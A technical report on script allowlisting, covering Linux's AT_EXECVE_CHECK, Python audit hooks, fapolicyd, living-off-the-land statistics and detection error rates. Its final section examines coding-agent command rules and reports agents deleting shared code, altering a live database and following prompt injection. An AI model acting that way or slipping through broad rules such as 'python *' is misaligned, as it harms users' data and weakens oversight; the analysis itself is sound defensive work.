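The idea came from CLIP OS, a hardened operating system developed by the French agency ANSSI. According to Salaün, the original implementation had been in use for more than a decade by 2024, with modified versions of Bash, Perl, Python, Java and other interpreters. This was practical because the CLIP OS developers could patch every interpreter they shipped. The standard kernel also has to work with interpreters that other people maintain, and its developers argued for years about how to add the feature. Salaün posted the first version on 12 December 2018 and the twenty-third exactly six years later.

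Edge (2022) recounts the first part of this history in *trusted_for() bounces off the merge window*. The 2018 proposal was a flag called O_MAYEXEC, which an interpreter would set when opening a file to indicate that it would run the contents. Al Viro, who maintains the kernel's file system layer, thought the check did not belong in the function for opening files. Salaün moved it to a function that checks permissions, but Viro did not like that either and suggested a separate system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel).

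Salaün then wrote a system call named trusted_for(). An interpreter would pass it an open file and the intended use, and get back zero or an error. Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what goes into Linux, declined it in April 2022. He disliked the name ("for WHAT? WHO TRUSTS? WHY?") and didn't want a new, non-standard system call with loosely defined options. But he didn't object to the feature itself, and suggested adding it to the existing permission check, an approach close to what Viro had already turned down.

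Salaün's slides for the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list one more abandoned design before the current one, which first appeared in version 19. The current design uses execveat, a system call that starts a program and can take a file that is already open. A new flag, AT_EXECVE_CHECK, makes the kernel carry out its checks on the file without running it. This seems better than the earlier designs because the interpreter gets the kernel's own launch decision and nobody has to maintain a second set of rules for scripts.

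### The check, step by step

Suppose the user has a version of sh that makes the check, on a machine where the administrator has turned enforcement on. The policy approves sh but not script.sh. When the user types `sh script.sh`:

1. The kernel checks sh, which the policy allows, and sh starts.
2. sh opens script.sh for reading.
3. sh calls execveat with AT_EXECVE_CHECK and passes it the open file.
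4. The kernel checks whether it would allow that file to execute, and returns zero for yes or an error code for no.
5. sh looks at a flag on its own process called SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE. The flag is on and the kernel returned an error, so sh refuses to run the script.

If the flag were off, sh would run the script whatever the kernel returned. As on Windows, the kernel enforces only the first step and relies on the interpreter for the rest.

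The Linux kernel documentation advises interpreters to pass the open file rather than its path in step 3, for the same reason that Windows hosts open a script before checking whether it is allowed to run.

An interpreter could always look up a file's execute permission itself, but the kernel also checks whether the administrator has blocked execution from that drive and applies the rules of any Linux security modules (kernel components that enforce extra policies, such as SELinux and IPE). The commit that added AT_EXECVE_CHECK to the Linux kernel also explains that interpreters need this flag because calling execveat without it would make the kernel try to start the file itself. A user who typed `python script.sh` might then end up running the script in Bash.

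Salaün, in *[PATCH v23 7/8] samples/check-exec*, provides a 205-line toy interpreter called inc as an example for interpreter developers. Its language has two commands, one that sets a counter from the user's input and one that adds to it. With the restriction on, inc runs a script that has execute permission and refuses one that doesn't. A real interpreter needs the same check wherever it loads code, which in Python includes every module import.

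### Two flags for four situations

Many Linux scripts have never had execute permission, because people always start them by passing their names to an interpreter. If every interpreter enforced the kernel's answer, those scripts would stop working. Linux therefore leaves enforcement off by default and lets the software that sets up a login session, container or system service turn it on for the processes it starts. Child processes inherit the setting.

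The second flag, SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE, makes an interpreter refuse code that doesn't come from a file, such as a command typed at a prompt or a line of code passed as an argument. The kernel has no file to check in these cases, so the interpreter can only accept all such code or refuse all of it. The flag is separate because many administrators want to restrict script files while still letting people type commands. If standard input comes from a file, the interpreter can check that file with the kernel and run it if the kernel approves.

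The kernel documentation suggests a use for each combination:

| RESTRICT_FILE | DENY_INTERACTIVE | What the interpreter should do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything, but still make the check so that the logs record the result | The default, and a way to prepare for enforcement |
| On | Off | Refuse script files that the kernel wouldn't execute, but accept typed commands | Sessions for trusted users who might run a malicious script by accident |
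| Off | On | Run any script file, but refuse typed commands | Services whose scripts another system already verifies, but whose file permissions aren't ready |
| On | On | Refuse both unapproved files and typed commands | System services that should run only trusted scripts, even if their users are untrusted |

The second combination prevents little more than accidents, since anyone who wants to run a blocked script can paste its contents at the prompt. Only the fourth combination restores something like default deny for scripts.

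Each flag has a lock that stops a process and its children from turning the flag off, and the documentation recommends using the locks everywhere except in testing. Interpreters shouldn't have a setting that lets users override the flags. A developer can also build an interpreter that ignores the flags and always enforces the check, which makes sense for a hardened system where every legitimate script already has the right permissions.

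Setting the flags requires no special privileges because the kernel only stores them and never enforces them. The Linux kernel's *security* commit that introduced the flags explains that they make sense only if the interpreter and all its parent processes are trusted. A malicious parent process could run its own code without any interpreter, or filter the interpreter's system calls to hide the flags from it.

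### What the policy has to provide

The check is only as strict as the policy it applies. On an ordinary Linux machine, a user who owns a file can give it execute permission. If the kernel requires nothing else, an attacker can write a script and mark it executable, and the script will pass the check.

The usual remedy is "write xor execute", a rule that lets a user write to a file or execute it, but not both. An administrator can mostly enforce this by blocking execution from drives that users can write to, including those that hold their own folders and temporary files, and by making program folders read-only. A user can still create a script, but the kernel won't approve it. This also stops developers and AI agents from running scripts they have just written.

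Linux can also verify a file's contents. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs use them. It can log the hashes for another computer to inspect (measurement) or block files whose hashes don't match known good values (appraisal). Another feature, dm-verity, checks each block of a read-only disk volume against stored hashes as the kernel reads it. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) can then allow code to run only if it comes from such a volume.

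The developers connected IMA to the new check in the same patch series that created it. Later, in November 2025, Huang (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/2] ipe*, posted patches that make IPE evaluate a script whenever an interpreter requests a check, so that `python script.py` gets the same integrity check as a compiled program. The Linux kernel documentation for IPE now describes this feature.

#### Libraries and other routes

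Shared libraries need to be checked just as scripts do. On Linux, a component called the dynamic linker loads most of them, and a user can make it load an extra one by setting an environment variable, so the linker has to check each library before loading it. Weimer (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec*, expected that linkers would have to check everything they load into memory.

ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, already has a modified linker that refuses to load libraries from drives where execution is blocked. But Salaün notes that the linker makes this decision without involving the kernel, so security modules can't influence it and the audit log doesn't record it. The modification also relies on assumptions specific to ChromeOS and wouldn't work on general-purpose Linux distributions.

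Jeff Xu, a Google engineer, raised a more basic objection in 2024. A program can read a file and place its contents in executable memory, so it hardly matters whether well-behaved programs check first. Steve Dower, a Python developer, replied in *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec* (2024) that an attacker must already be running code to do this, and that on a properly configured system that code has to pass the check. Dower conceded that the scheme fails if the machine has a copy of Python that doesn't make the check, because the attacker can use that copy.

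The aim is to stop attackers from running any code of their own. Salaün gives much the same reply about other tricks, such as copying a script into a temporary file that exists only in memory. An attacker who can do that is already running their own code, and it's too late for this control to help, which is a reasonable limit for a security feature.

### The dispute over O_DENY_WRITE

Another process could change the script in the short time between the kernel approving it in step 4 and the interpreter reading it. Passing the open file doesn't prevent this, because the file's contents can change while it's open. Compiled programs don't have this problem, since the kernel normally blocks changes to a program file while the program is running.

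In August 2025, Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed giving scripts the same protection. An interpreter would open the script with a new flag, O_DENY_WRITE, which would prevent anyone from changing the file until the interpreter closed it.

Christian Brauner, another maintainer of the file system layer, refused. He told Salaün to "change the apps" and stop adding special cases to the kernel for a job that interpreters should do themselves. Brauner also expected the flag to break existing software, since any program could suddenly make a file unwritable.

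In the discussion of *[RFC PATCH v1 1/2] fs* (Salaün, 2025), Jann Horn of Google gave the example of an ordinary user who might open a configuration file with the new flag and so prevent the administrator from updating it. Very early versions of Linux had a similar flag, and the developers disabled it because attackers used it in this way. Salaün accepted the point and soon abandoned the proposal.

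#### Whether the gap matters

Several developers weren't convinced there was a problem to solve. Aleksa Sarai, who works on containers at SUSE, asked for a detailed threat model that set out what the attacker could do and how the system recognised approved files. An attacker with broad administrative powers, for example, has many ways to run code without using an interpreter. Theodore Ts'o, a longtime kernel developer, wanted a single design document and an example of an attack that AT_EXECVE_CHECK would block. Salaün gave essentially the old example of passing an unapproved file to sh.

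Andy Lutomirski considered the proposal under two plausible policies. If the policy allows any script on a drive that permits execution, an edited script is still allowed, so blocking the edit serves no purpose. If the policy allows only scripts on a read-only drive, nobody can edit them anyway. Lutomirski thought AT_EXECVE_CHECK was useful in both cases but could see no use for O_DENY_WRITE in either. Florian Weimer similarly asked why a script that an attacker can write to isn't simply a configuration mistake.

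Salaün largely agreed. On a secure system, only trusted software can update executable files, so the gap matters mostly on general-purpose distributions and developers' machines. Even there, it may be more likely to cause a bug than a security problem, when an interpreter reads a script that an update has only half replaced. The gap matters more to an organisation that lets people edit scripts but wants an accurate record of what ran.

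Roberto Sassu, who works on IMA, showed how such a record could be wrong. When IMA records a file's hash, it normally reports whether another program has the file open for writing. It skips this step for files that are about to execute, because it relies on the kernel to block writes to them. But scripts now go through the same check without that protection. An attacker could open a script for writing, wait for IMA to record the genuine contents and then change them, and a computer inspecting the log would not detect the change. Sassu thought IMA could fix this by checking for open writers for scripts too, without blocking them. This seems the best outcome of the discussion, because it identified a specific attack and a remedy that doesn't affect other software.

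#### Alternatives to blocking writes

An interpreter is still vulnerable if it copies the script into memory before checking the file, because an attacker can let it copy a malicious version and then restore the approved text before the check.

Sarai suggested that interpreters could use a private memory mapping, which makes a file's contents available in memory. Sarai believed the mapping would not reflect later changes to the file, but Lutomirski tried it in Python and found that it did. Serge Hallyn got the opposite result, but Horn pointed out that Python hadn't yet written Hallyn's change to the file. Hallyn then repeated the test in C and got the same result as Lutomirski.

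Lutomirski proposed that the kernel give the interpreter a snapshot, a copy of the file that later edits wouldn't affect. The interpreter could check and run the snapshot while other programs kept editing the original. Salaün called this the best solution but doubted it could be efficient without support from each file system, and wasn't sure it was worth the work.

Lutomirski also criticised AT_EXECVE_CHECK more broadly because it doesn't specify which language the interpreter is about to run. A harmless Python script might do something quite different if an attacker passes it to Bash. Lutomirski would have preferred a system call that describes how the interpreter will use the file. Salaün replied that the check only determines whether the kernel would execute the file, and that Torvalds had asked for it to follow the kernel's existing rules. The check can't prevent such an attack, though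 it would require an approved file that happens to do damage in another language, which is probably rare.

### What Python offers

Python had places for such a check well before the kernel did. In 2019, Python 3.8 added two features that Dower had proposed in a design document, PEP 578. The first is audit hooks, functions that Python calls when a program does something a security team might care about, such as compiling code, importing a module or starting another program. A hook can record the event or raise an error to stop it.

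The second feature is a function called open_code, which Python uses instead of its normal file-opening function when it is about to run a file's contents. By default the two functions do the same thing, but an organisation that builds its own version of Python can add a check to open_code and refuse any file that fails. This is a natural place to use AT_EXECVE_CHECK, because Python already distinguishes here between files it will run and files it will only read.

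Neither feature restricts anything until somebody writes a policy for it. Malicious code can get around a hook written in Python if both run in the same process, so an organisation that wants to enforce a policy should write its hooks in C and install them before Python runs any scripts.

Dower's spython project is an example of a restricted Python built on these features. Salaün cites it as work towards a limited interpreter that doesn't accept code as an argument or through a pipe, and links to a proof of concept that adds the kernel check. The proof of concept was written for version 19 of the kernel patches, so it shows that the approach is feasible but isn't a finished product. Python makes it easy for a script to run text as code, so even a complete version would depend on approved scripts not doing this with text from elsewhere.

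### Who uses the check, and what fapolicyd does meanwhile

It isn't clear that any widely used interpreter asks the kernel to check scripts by default in late 2026. In the abstract for an August 2025 talk, Salaün (2025) still listed interpreters among the next steps. He also listed easier ways to turn on the flags, possibly through systemd, which starts services on most Linux distributions. Huang likewise warns in the November patches that IPE won't cover existing interpreters until their developers add the call.

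The most active work seems to be on specialised systems. Microsoft mentions support for Bash and Python among its open-source contributions related to Azure Linux with OS Guard, a hardened version of its Linux distribution. CLIP OS and ChromeOS have their own, older mechanisms.

Administrators should therefore assume that an ordinary copy of Python, Perl or Bash doesn't make the check, even on a new kernel. They can test this by setting SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE for a session and giving the interpreter a harmless script without execute permission. If the script runs, the interpreter isn't enforcing the flag.

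Fapolicyd, the Linux allowlisting tool that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, works even with interpreters that haven't been modified to use AT_EXECVE_CHECK. It uses a kernel feature called fanotify, which can pause a program that is trying to open a file until fapolicyd allows or refuses the request. When Python opens a script, fapolicyd can identify both the program and the file, so a rule can refuse any Python file that isn't on the trusted list.

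The drawback is that fapolicyd has to use the file's type and the program opening it to infer whether the file will be run or just read, while an interpreter has this information directly. A script that looks like plain text may get through. A rule strict enough to catch it could also stop Python from reading ordinary data, and a rule that covers every program could stop a developer from opening their own script in an editor. Code that a user types at a prompt never passes through a file, so fapolicyd can't block it.

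## What the evidence says about attacks and about allowlisting

Extending an allowlist to scripts takes effort and interferes with people's work. Whether it's worth it depends on how often attackers use interpreters and other trusted programs, and how well an allowlist stops them when they do. The best-known figures measure only the first.

### How often malware uses system tools

*Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021) was the first large-scale count of programs that live off the land. The researchers collected 31.8 million Windows programs, all but about 741,000 of them malware. For roughly half, they obtained a behaviour report from VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files on an isolated machine and records what they do. They counted a program as living off the land if its report showed at least one use of a legitimate system tool.

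In the ordinary malware collections, an average of 9.41 per cent of samples used system tools, with a range from 5.42 to 12.72 per cent. The rate was 26.26 per cent for malware from advanced persistent threats, such as intelligence services. The researchers gathered these files from published reports on such groups, and had behaviour reports for 7,668 of the files. Most malware families rarely used system tools, but in a few families nearly every sample did.

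The definition is broad and covers much that has nothing to do with bypassing an allowlist. The advanced attackers' malware used ping, which tests network connections, more than any other tool. Malware often pings its own machine just to delay its next step. Other samples edited Windows settings or stopped security software. But running other code through a trusted program was also among the most common purposes. For example, the ransomware Cerber ran a malicious script through Windows Script Host and then loaded a malicious library through rundll32.

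A more basic problem with using these figures to judge allowlisting is that every sample in the study was a compiled program file. On a machine under default deny, the launch check would normally have blocked that file before it could start ping or anything else. Barr-Smith and colleagues left out human attackers who type commands or run scripts over a remote connection, because it's hard to collect a representative set of such attacks. The study therefore mostly covers attacks that an allowlist is good at stopping and leaves out the ones most likely to get past it.

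### What security companies count

Security companies see human attackers because they monitor their customers' machines. Bitdefender reported in The Hacker News (2025) that, in an analysis of 700,000 security incidents, 84 per cent of the high-severity ones involved living-off-the-land binaries. Each incident was a chain of related events rather than a single alert.

The two sources counted different things, so the gap between their figures doesn't mean that the practice tripled after the academic study. Bitdefender counted intrusions, which can last for days and involve hundreds of commands, and one use of PowerShell is enough to put an intrusion in its 84 per cent. The academic study counted individual files, most of which ran briefly on a test machine.

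CrowdStrike, another security company, classed 62 per cent of its detections in the last quarter of 2021 as "malware-free". A blog post by Hive Security (2026) gives CrowdStrike's figure for 2024 as 79 per cent and presents it as the share of attacks that used Windows' own programs. That overstates the figure, because CrowdStrike's category also covers the use of stolen passwords. An intruder who signs in as an employee and reads their email could count as malware-free.

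Both companies draw their figures from their own customers, and both sell products to defend against these attacks. Still, the figures make it unlikely that misuse of trusted tools is rare in serious intrusions.

Reports of attackers using PowerShell don't show that allowlists are failing, because most of the machines attacked probably had no allowlist. Store (2023) observes in *Living Off the Land as a Defender* that the tools built into operating systems "are rarely blocked". Even where there was an allowlist, the administrator may have deliberately permitted PowerShell, or the attacker may have used it only to list files, which needs no unapproved code.

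Incident counts also leave out attacks that failed early. If an allowlist blocks the first malicious program, the attack may never become a high-severity incident. Bitdefender's 84 per cent would then come mostly from machines where nothing stopped the attacker at the start, and it could stay high even if allowlisting worked very well.

### A test of antivirus, and what it suggests about allowlists

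Barr-Smith and colleagues also installed ten popular antivirus products on up-to-date Windows 10 machines and tried to start a reverse shell, a program that connects out to the attacker and carries out the commands it receives. They used six trusted Windows tools to start it: ftp, mshta, WMIC, rundll32, regsvr32 and bitsadmin. Antivirus detected the attack in four of the 60 combinations of product and tool.

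The researchers told the vendors and repeated the test nine months later. The products now detected 25 of the 60 attacks. But when the researchers changed or disguised the malicious code but launched it the same way, 19 of those 25 got through. Many vendors had evidently learned to recognise the researchers' code rather than the misuse of the tool. Some said that stricter rules would raise too many false alarms.

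An App Control policy with script enforcement and Microsoft's recommended block list would probably have blocked several of the attacks that antivirus missed in the test. Script enforcement stops mshta from running any code, and the block list stops WMIC from starting. Rundll32 and regsvr32 could still start, but Windows would check any library they tried to load. Disguising the code wouldn't have helped the attacker, because the policy doesn't depend on recognising bad code. AppLocker with only its default rules would probably have done much worse, because those rules allow everything in the Windows folder and leave libraries unchecked.

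This is reasoning from how the products work, not a measurement. A proper test would run the same attacks against several policies, from a broad publisher rule to a narrow one with script enforcement. It would also record how much legitimate work each policy blocked, since a policy that blocks everything would stop every attack.

### Official advice and how many follow it

Governments strongly recommend allowlisting, and Australia publishes figures on how many of its agencies have implemented it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) rates organisations from Maturity Level 0 to 3 on each of the Essential Eight measures, one of which is application control. Since July 2022, government policy has required the main group of federal bodies to reach Level 2 on all eight.

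ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) gives the share of federal bodies at Level 2 or above:

| Financial year | Application control | All eight measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 36% | 15% |
| 2024–25 | 48% | 22% |

In November 2023, ASD made Level 2 harder to reach, partly because attackers were increasingly living off the land. Organisations had to review their rules every year and apply Microsoft's block list, which had previously been a Level 3 requirement. Many agencies that had met the old standard apparently had an allowlist without the block list, so the drop in 2023–24 doesn't mean that agencies were switching application control off.

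The figures come from a survey in which agencies report on themselves. In 2025, 180 bodies (94 per cent) replied, and the Level 2 requirement applied to 101 of them. An agency can also count an alternative measure towards the requirement if it gives equivalent protection, so the 48 per cent only approximates how many agencies comply and how many run an allowlist. About half fall short even though a government security agency advises them, so uptake among ordinary companies is probably lower.

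Outsiders can't check whether agencies with application control had fewer break-ins. The raw data may exist, since ASD responded to 408 incidents reported by government bodies in 2024–25. But ASD publishes only anonymous totals, because details about individual agencies could help attackers choose targets.

Australia is replacing the Essential Eight. On 15 October 2026, ASD launched the ASD Essentials, whose chapter on enterprise IT builds on the Essential Eight. Organisations must keep meeting their existing obligations until regulators announce changes, and ASD will maintain both frameworks in the meantime. iTnews reports that ASD will retire the Essential Eight within two years (*ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*). According to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, organisations will report their security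 area by area, so later figures may not be comparable with those in the table.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) for defence organisations and their suppliers on 3 September 2026. According to the NSA (2026) announcement, the guide prioritises defences against AI-enhanced threats such as automated reconnaissance and living off the land. The guide has four tiers of measures. "Implement strict application allowlisting" is the eighth of nine items in Tier 0, which lists the things to do immediately.

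Under that heading, the guide tells readers to enforce policies that let only signed software run. This alone would still permit PowerShell and MSBuild. The guide also tells readers to monitor for abnormal applications, scripts and living-off-the-land tools, which partly covers the gap.

The NSA describes the Tier 0 measures as "high-impact, low-complexity actions". For allowlisting, "low-complexity" is hard to reconcile with the Australian experience. According to the guide, its measures also proved resilient against AI-generated attack plans. That is encouraging, but the result applies to the whole set, which includes prompt software updates and stronger sign-in checks, so it provides little evidence of how much allowlisting contributes.

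Advice on living off the land also emphasizes monitoring. CISA and partner agencies issued joint guidance on the technique in 2024. *Living off the Local Model* (2026), a paper on how intruders could misuse the language models built into some web browsers, cites that guidance to explain how attackers use legitimate software to blend into normal operations. The paper concludes that defenders have to look at how a program behaves, because the program itself is genuine.

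### What it costs

Much of the cost of allowlisting is staff time, and the amount depends heavily on what people do with their computers. ThreatLocker sells allowlisting software, but its *NSA Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene recommends allowlisting, Zero Trust controls* concedes that with older products, administrators had to build the list by hand and revise it whenever an approved application changed, and users "struggled to do anything at all". ThreatLocker says its own product avoids most of this by cataloguing the software already on a machine and recognising more than 16,000 applications. That should make the first list quicker to write, but the company still has to decide which of those applications to trust.

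In an invented but plausible example, a company has 200 approved applications, each updated once a month, and publisher rules cover 180 of them. The other 20 need new hashes every month. If each hash takes half an hour to check and record, the work takes ten hours a month, which most IT departments could manage.

Suppose the company also employs 50 programmers, who each write or change ten scripts a day. Approving every version would mean 500 decisions a day. At two minutes each, these would keep two people busy full time, and two minutes isn't long enough to review a script properly. The programmers would also spend much of the day waiting for approval. The company will probably exempt their machines or let them run any script.

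Old systems are another obstacle. In the Australian survey, 59 per cent of government bodies said outdated technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71 per cent a year earlier. ASD reports that the main reasons for keeping it were a lack of dedicated funding and no workable replacement. These answers concern all eight measures, so they don't show how much outdated technology affected application control.

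A rollout can also fail without anyone formally abandoning it. To stop complaints, an administrator may leave the policy in audit mode for another month or approve a whole folder. The organisation still officially has an allowlist, and a survey that relies on self-reporting may well count it.

### Detecting misuse of permitted programs

A company that has to allow PowerShell can at least monitor its use. Detection software starts from logs of each new process, which typically record the program, the account, the process that started it and the text of the command. On Linux, according to *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024), this information comes mainly from auditing systems such as auditd, which also record file changes and network connections. PowerShell can also log the contents of the scripts it runs, which helps when the command contains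 only a script's name.

Which program started another is a useful clue to an attack. Windows Explorer starts Word whenever somebody double-clicks a document, but Word has little reason to start PowerShell, and when it does, the document may be malicious. *ProblemChild* (2020) describes a system that looks for anomalous pairs of parent and child programs. Elastic's MSBuild alert applies the same idea to a single program. The clue is weaker when the attacker works from a command prompt, because administrators also start most of these tools from there.

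Other systems judge the text of the command. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) rests on the hypothesis that certain words, symbols and combinations of them are more common in malicious commands than in harmless ones. A program called a classifier learns these patterns from labelled examples and scores new commands. This should generalise better than a fixed rule, since the same attack can be written in many ways. The 2024 paper on reverse shells gives two commands with the same effect, one built from standard shell tools and the other a single line of PHP. They share little text, so a rule written for one would miss the other.

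A classifier needs many labelled examples, but companies have few confirmed attacks to learn from. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) describes a system designed around analysts' limited time. It picks samples for a security expert to label, learns from the labels, and repeats the process.

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) has a language model write the examples instead. The designers made two catalogues for the same set of Windows programs, one of known abuses and one of normal uses. The system picks an entry, such as an ordinary software build with MSBuild, and asks the model for a matching command. For malicious examples, another step checks whether the command looks suspicious. Including harmless uses of the same programs is sensible, because otherwise the classifier might learn that MSBuild is always malicious. However, the invented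 commands may be tidier than the ones real administrators type.

#### Error rates

Classifiers can be much more accurate in development than against a new attacker. *SENTINEL* (2026) reports results for an earlier system, LOLWTC, which judges commands by hand-chosen features. LOLWTC correctly classified 93.83 per cent of the commands in its validation data, but only 52 per cent of those associated with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that relies heavily on living off the land, and 48 per cent of disguised commands. *SENTINEL*'s explanation is that encoding a command destroys the features LOLWTC depends on.

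These numbers come from researchers presenting a rival system, who had a reason to choose hard tests. The pattern is still believable because it matches the antivirus experiment, where changing the code defeated most of the new detections. To try to avoid this problem, *SENTINEL* combines several methods, including one meant to be unaffected by disguise and one that analyzes commands in sequence.

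Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake that have very different consequences. A missed attack may be disastrous but is rare, because attacks are rare, while false alarms are individually harmless but can be extremely common. Suppose a company's computers run a million relevant commands a day and ten of them are malicious. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the malicious commands finds nine. The table shows how many harmless commands it also flags.

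| Share of harmless commands flagged | False alarms per day | Real attacks flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

In general, if a fraction *p* of commands are malicious, and the detector flags a fraction *d* of the malicious commands and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

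*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, *f* has to be about as small for the alarms to be much use. A detector that is wrong about one harmless command in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms a day at this company. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 80 hours, or the full working day of ten analysts. If LOLWTC's 6 per cent error rate applied to harmless commands, the company would get over 60,000 false alarms a day.

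Barr-Smith and colleagues' study of malware samples measured rates that allow a similar calculation. They found that 2.05 per cent of the harmless programs they examined also used the system tools, most often to run other code, as malware did. Suppose a company flagged every new program that used one of these tools. If ten of 10,000 new programs were malicious, it would flag about 205 harmless programs and, at the average rate for ordinary malware, probably only one of the malicious ones.

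Companies can wait for several suspicious events on the same machine before investigating an alarm, or give priority to the machines that matter most. Store proposes flexible baselines, which compare activity with what is normal for the network. These methods reduce the work, but they also give a quick or careful attacker a better chance of finishing unnoticed.

An allowlist can make detection easier by reducing the number of commands to judge. If the company blocks PowerShell and MSBuild everywhere except on the computers of the few people who need them, the million daily commands might fall to 100,000. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, analysts would have 100 false alarms a day to check instead of 1,000. The log would also show attempts to start a blocked program, and on an accountant's computer an attempt to start a compiler is unusual enough to be worth a phone call. But the remaining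 commands would come mostly from administrators and programmers, whose normal work is the hardest to tell apart from an attack.

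## What a launch check and command rules see of an AI agent

Suppose someone in an accounts department asks a coding agent, an AI agent built mainly to write and run software, to find duplicate invoice numbers in a spreadsheet. The computer's allowlist permits Python, a shell and the agent's own program. The agent writes a short Python program called duplicates.py and runs it. Python stops with an error because the program looks for a column named "Invoice" and the spreadsheet has "Invoice No". The agent reads the error, corrects the name and runs the program again, and it prints the duplicates.

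| What the agent does | What the launch check evaluates |
|---|---|
| Writes duplicates.py | Nothing, because no program starts |
| Runs `python duplicates.py` | The shell, Python and the libraries Python loads, all approved |
| Reads the error | Nothing |
| Edits duplicates.py | Nothing |
| Runs `python duplicates.py` again | The same approved files as before |

The two runs leave the same record, although their code is different. If the second run's code had also deleted the spreadsheet, the two records would still look the same.

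Ordinary security logs add a little. In describing how it monitors its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI (2026) explains that such logs mostly show what happened, for example that a process started, a file changed or something tried to connect to the network. Here they would show that Python started twice with the same command and that duplicates.py changed in between, but not why the agent changed it or what the user had asked for.

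With a version of Python that checks scripts with the operating system, the record would at least include duplicates.py. But nobody has approved that file, so a strict policy would block both runs, including the one that does what the user wanted.

### Why the usual remedies don't fit

An administrator can block MSBuild on an accountant's computer to stop an attacker from running code through it, because the accountant doesn't use MSBuild. The agent in the example uses Python for its assigned work and couldn't test its program without it. If the agent switched to another permitted interpreter, the administrator would have the same problem again.

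The agent can still do harm, with or without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may go further than the user wanted to finish the task, or misjudge what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that somebody planted in a web page or file, which is called prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said at the time that it didn't see this in practice. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes two that didn't need any program an allowlist would refuse. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. In the other, an agent tried to alter a live database.

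Approving each script in advance is poorly suited to this kind of work. If the agent takes 30 seconds to write or correct a program and a reviewer takes two minutes to read it, the agent would be idle for four-fifths of the time, even with a reviewer always available. The reviewer would also spend the first two minutes on a program that fails as soon as it runs. An administrator could instead have the computer record the hash of every file the agent writes, but that would approve whatever the agent produced. Script approval makes more sense once the program works. If the department wants to run duplicates.py every month, somebody can review the working version and add it to the list.

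A restricted language suits some agents better than others. An agent that only answers questions about sales figures might need just a few fixed database queries. A coding agent has to open files, start other programs and run tests, and a restricted language usually removes these abilities.

### Rules about commands

Coding agents add a further check. When the language model proposes a command, the software around the model compares the command's text with a set of rules before running it. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, enforces these rules itself rather than relying on the model, so instructions to the model don't change which commands are allowed.

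The main tools differ in the details. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Rules* for Codex, and Google's *Policy engine* for Gemini CLI. For GitHub Copilot, it uses GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* for the command-line version and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* for the version in the Visual Studio Code editor.

| Tool | What a rule can do | Which rule wins in a conflict |
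|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allow, ask or deny | Deny, then ask, then allow |
| Codex | Allow, prompt or forbid | The strictest |
| Gemini CLI | Allow, ask or deny | The one with the highest priority number |
| Copilot, command line | Allow or deny | Deny |
| Copilot, Visual Studio Code | Allow or require approval | Require approval |

In most of these tools, a strict rule overrides a lenient one, as in App Control. In Claude Code this holds even when the lenient rule is more specific, so a user who denies all commands for a cloud service can't allow one harmless command that lists files. Gemini CLI instead ranks rules by number, and an administrator's rule always outranks a user's. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Google ended access to Gemini CLI for consumer accounts in June 2026. It points those users to its Antigravity products, where deny rules take priority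 over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, according to enola.dev.

The tools also differ in which commands the rules cover. Codex's rules decide what may run *outside* its sandbox. By default, Codex runs commands inside the sandbox without asking, so duplicates.py might never need approval. Claude Code's rules cover every shell command, although a built-in set of read-only commands, such as the one that lists a folder, runs without a prompt.

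If no rule matches a command that could change something, agents usually ask the user. This is weaker than default deny, because the user can let an unknown command through with one click. When Gemini CLI runs unattended, it treats "ask" as a refusal, which makes it a default-deny system.

#### How a rule matches a command

Most rules match the beginning of a command, which is called prefix matching. In Claude Code, the rule `git log *` allows any command that starts with `git log`, which lists past changes to a project. The rule `git *` allows any git command, including those that delete work. A rule with no asterisk matches one exact command.

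A shell can run several commands from a single line, so checking only the start of the line would miss the later commands. Claude Code and Codex both try to split such lines and check each command separately. In OpenAI's example, the user has allowed `git add`, and the agent proposes a line that runs `git add` and then deletes everything on the disk. Codex checks the deletion separately, so the rule for `git add` isn't enough to allow the line. If a line uses more complicated shell features, Codex applies the rules to the whole line as one command.

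Users create many rules by answering permission prompts. When Claude Code asks whether it may run a project's tests, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for future sessions in the same project. Copilot can also save a rule for an exact command or a prefix. Codex may suggest a prefix rule, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully before accepting.

### When the rule permits an interpreter

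A user who gets tired of approving `python duplicates.py` may write a rule for `python *`. That rule approves any Python program the agent writes, just as an allowlist that permits an interpreter permits any script run through it. A rule for the exact command `python duplicates.py` is narrower, but it still approves every later version of the file, because it matches only the command's text and the agent can edit the file.

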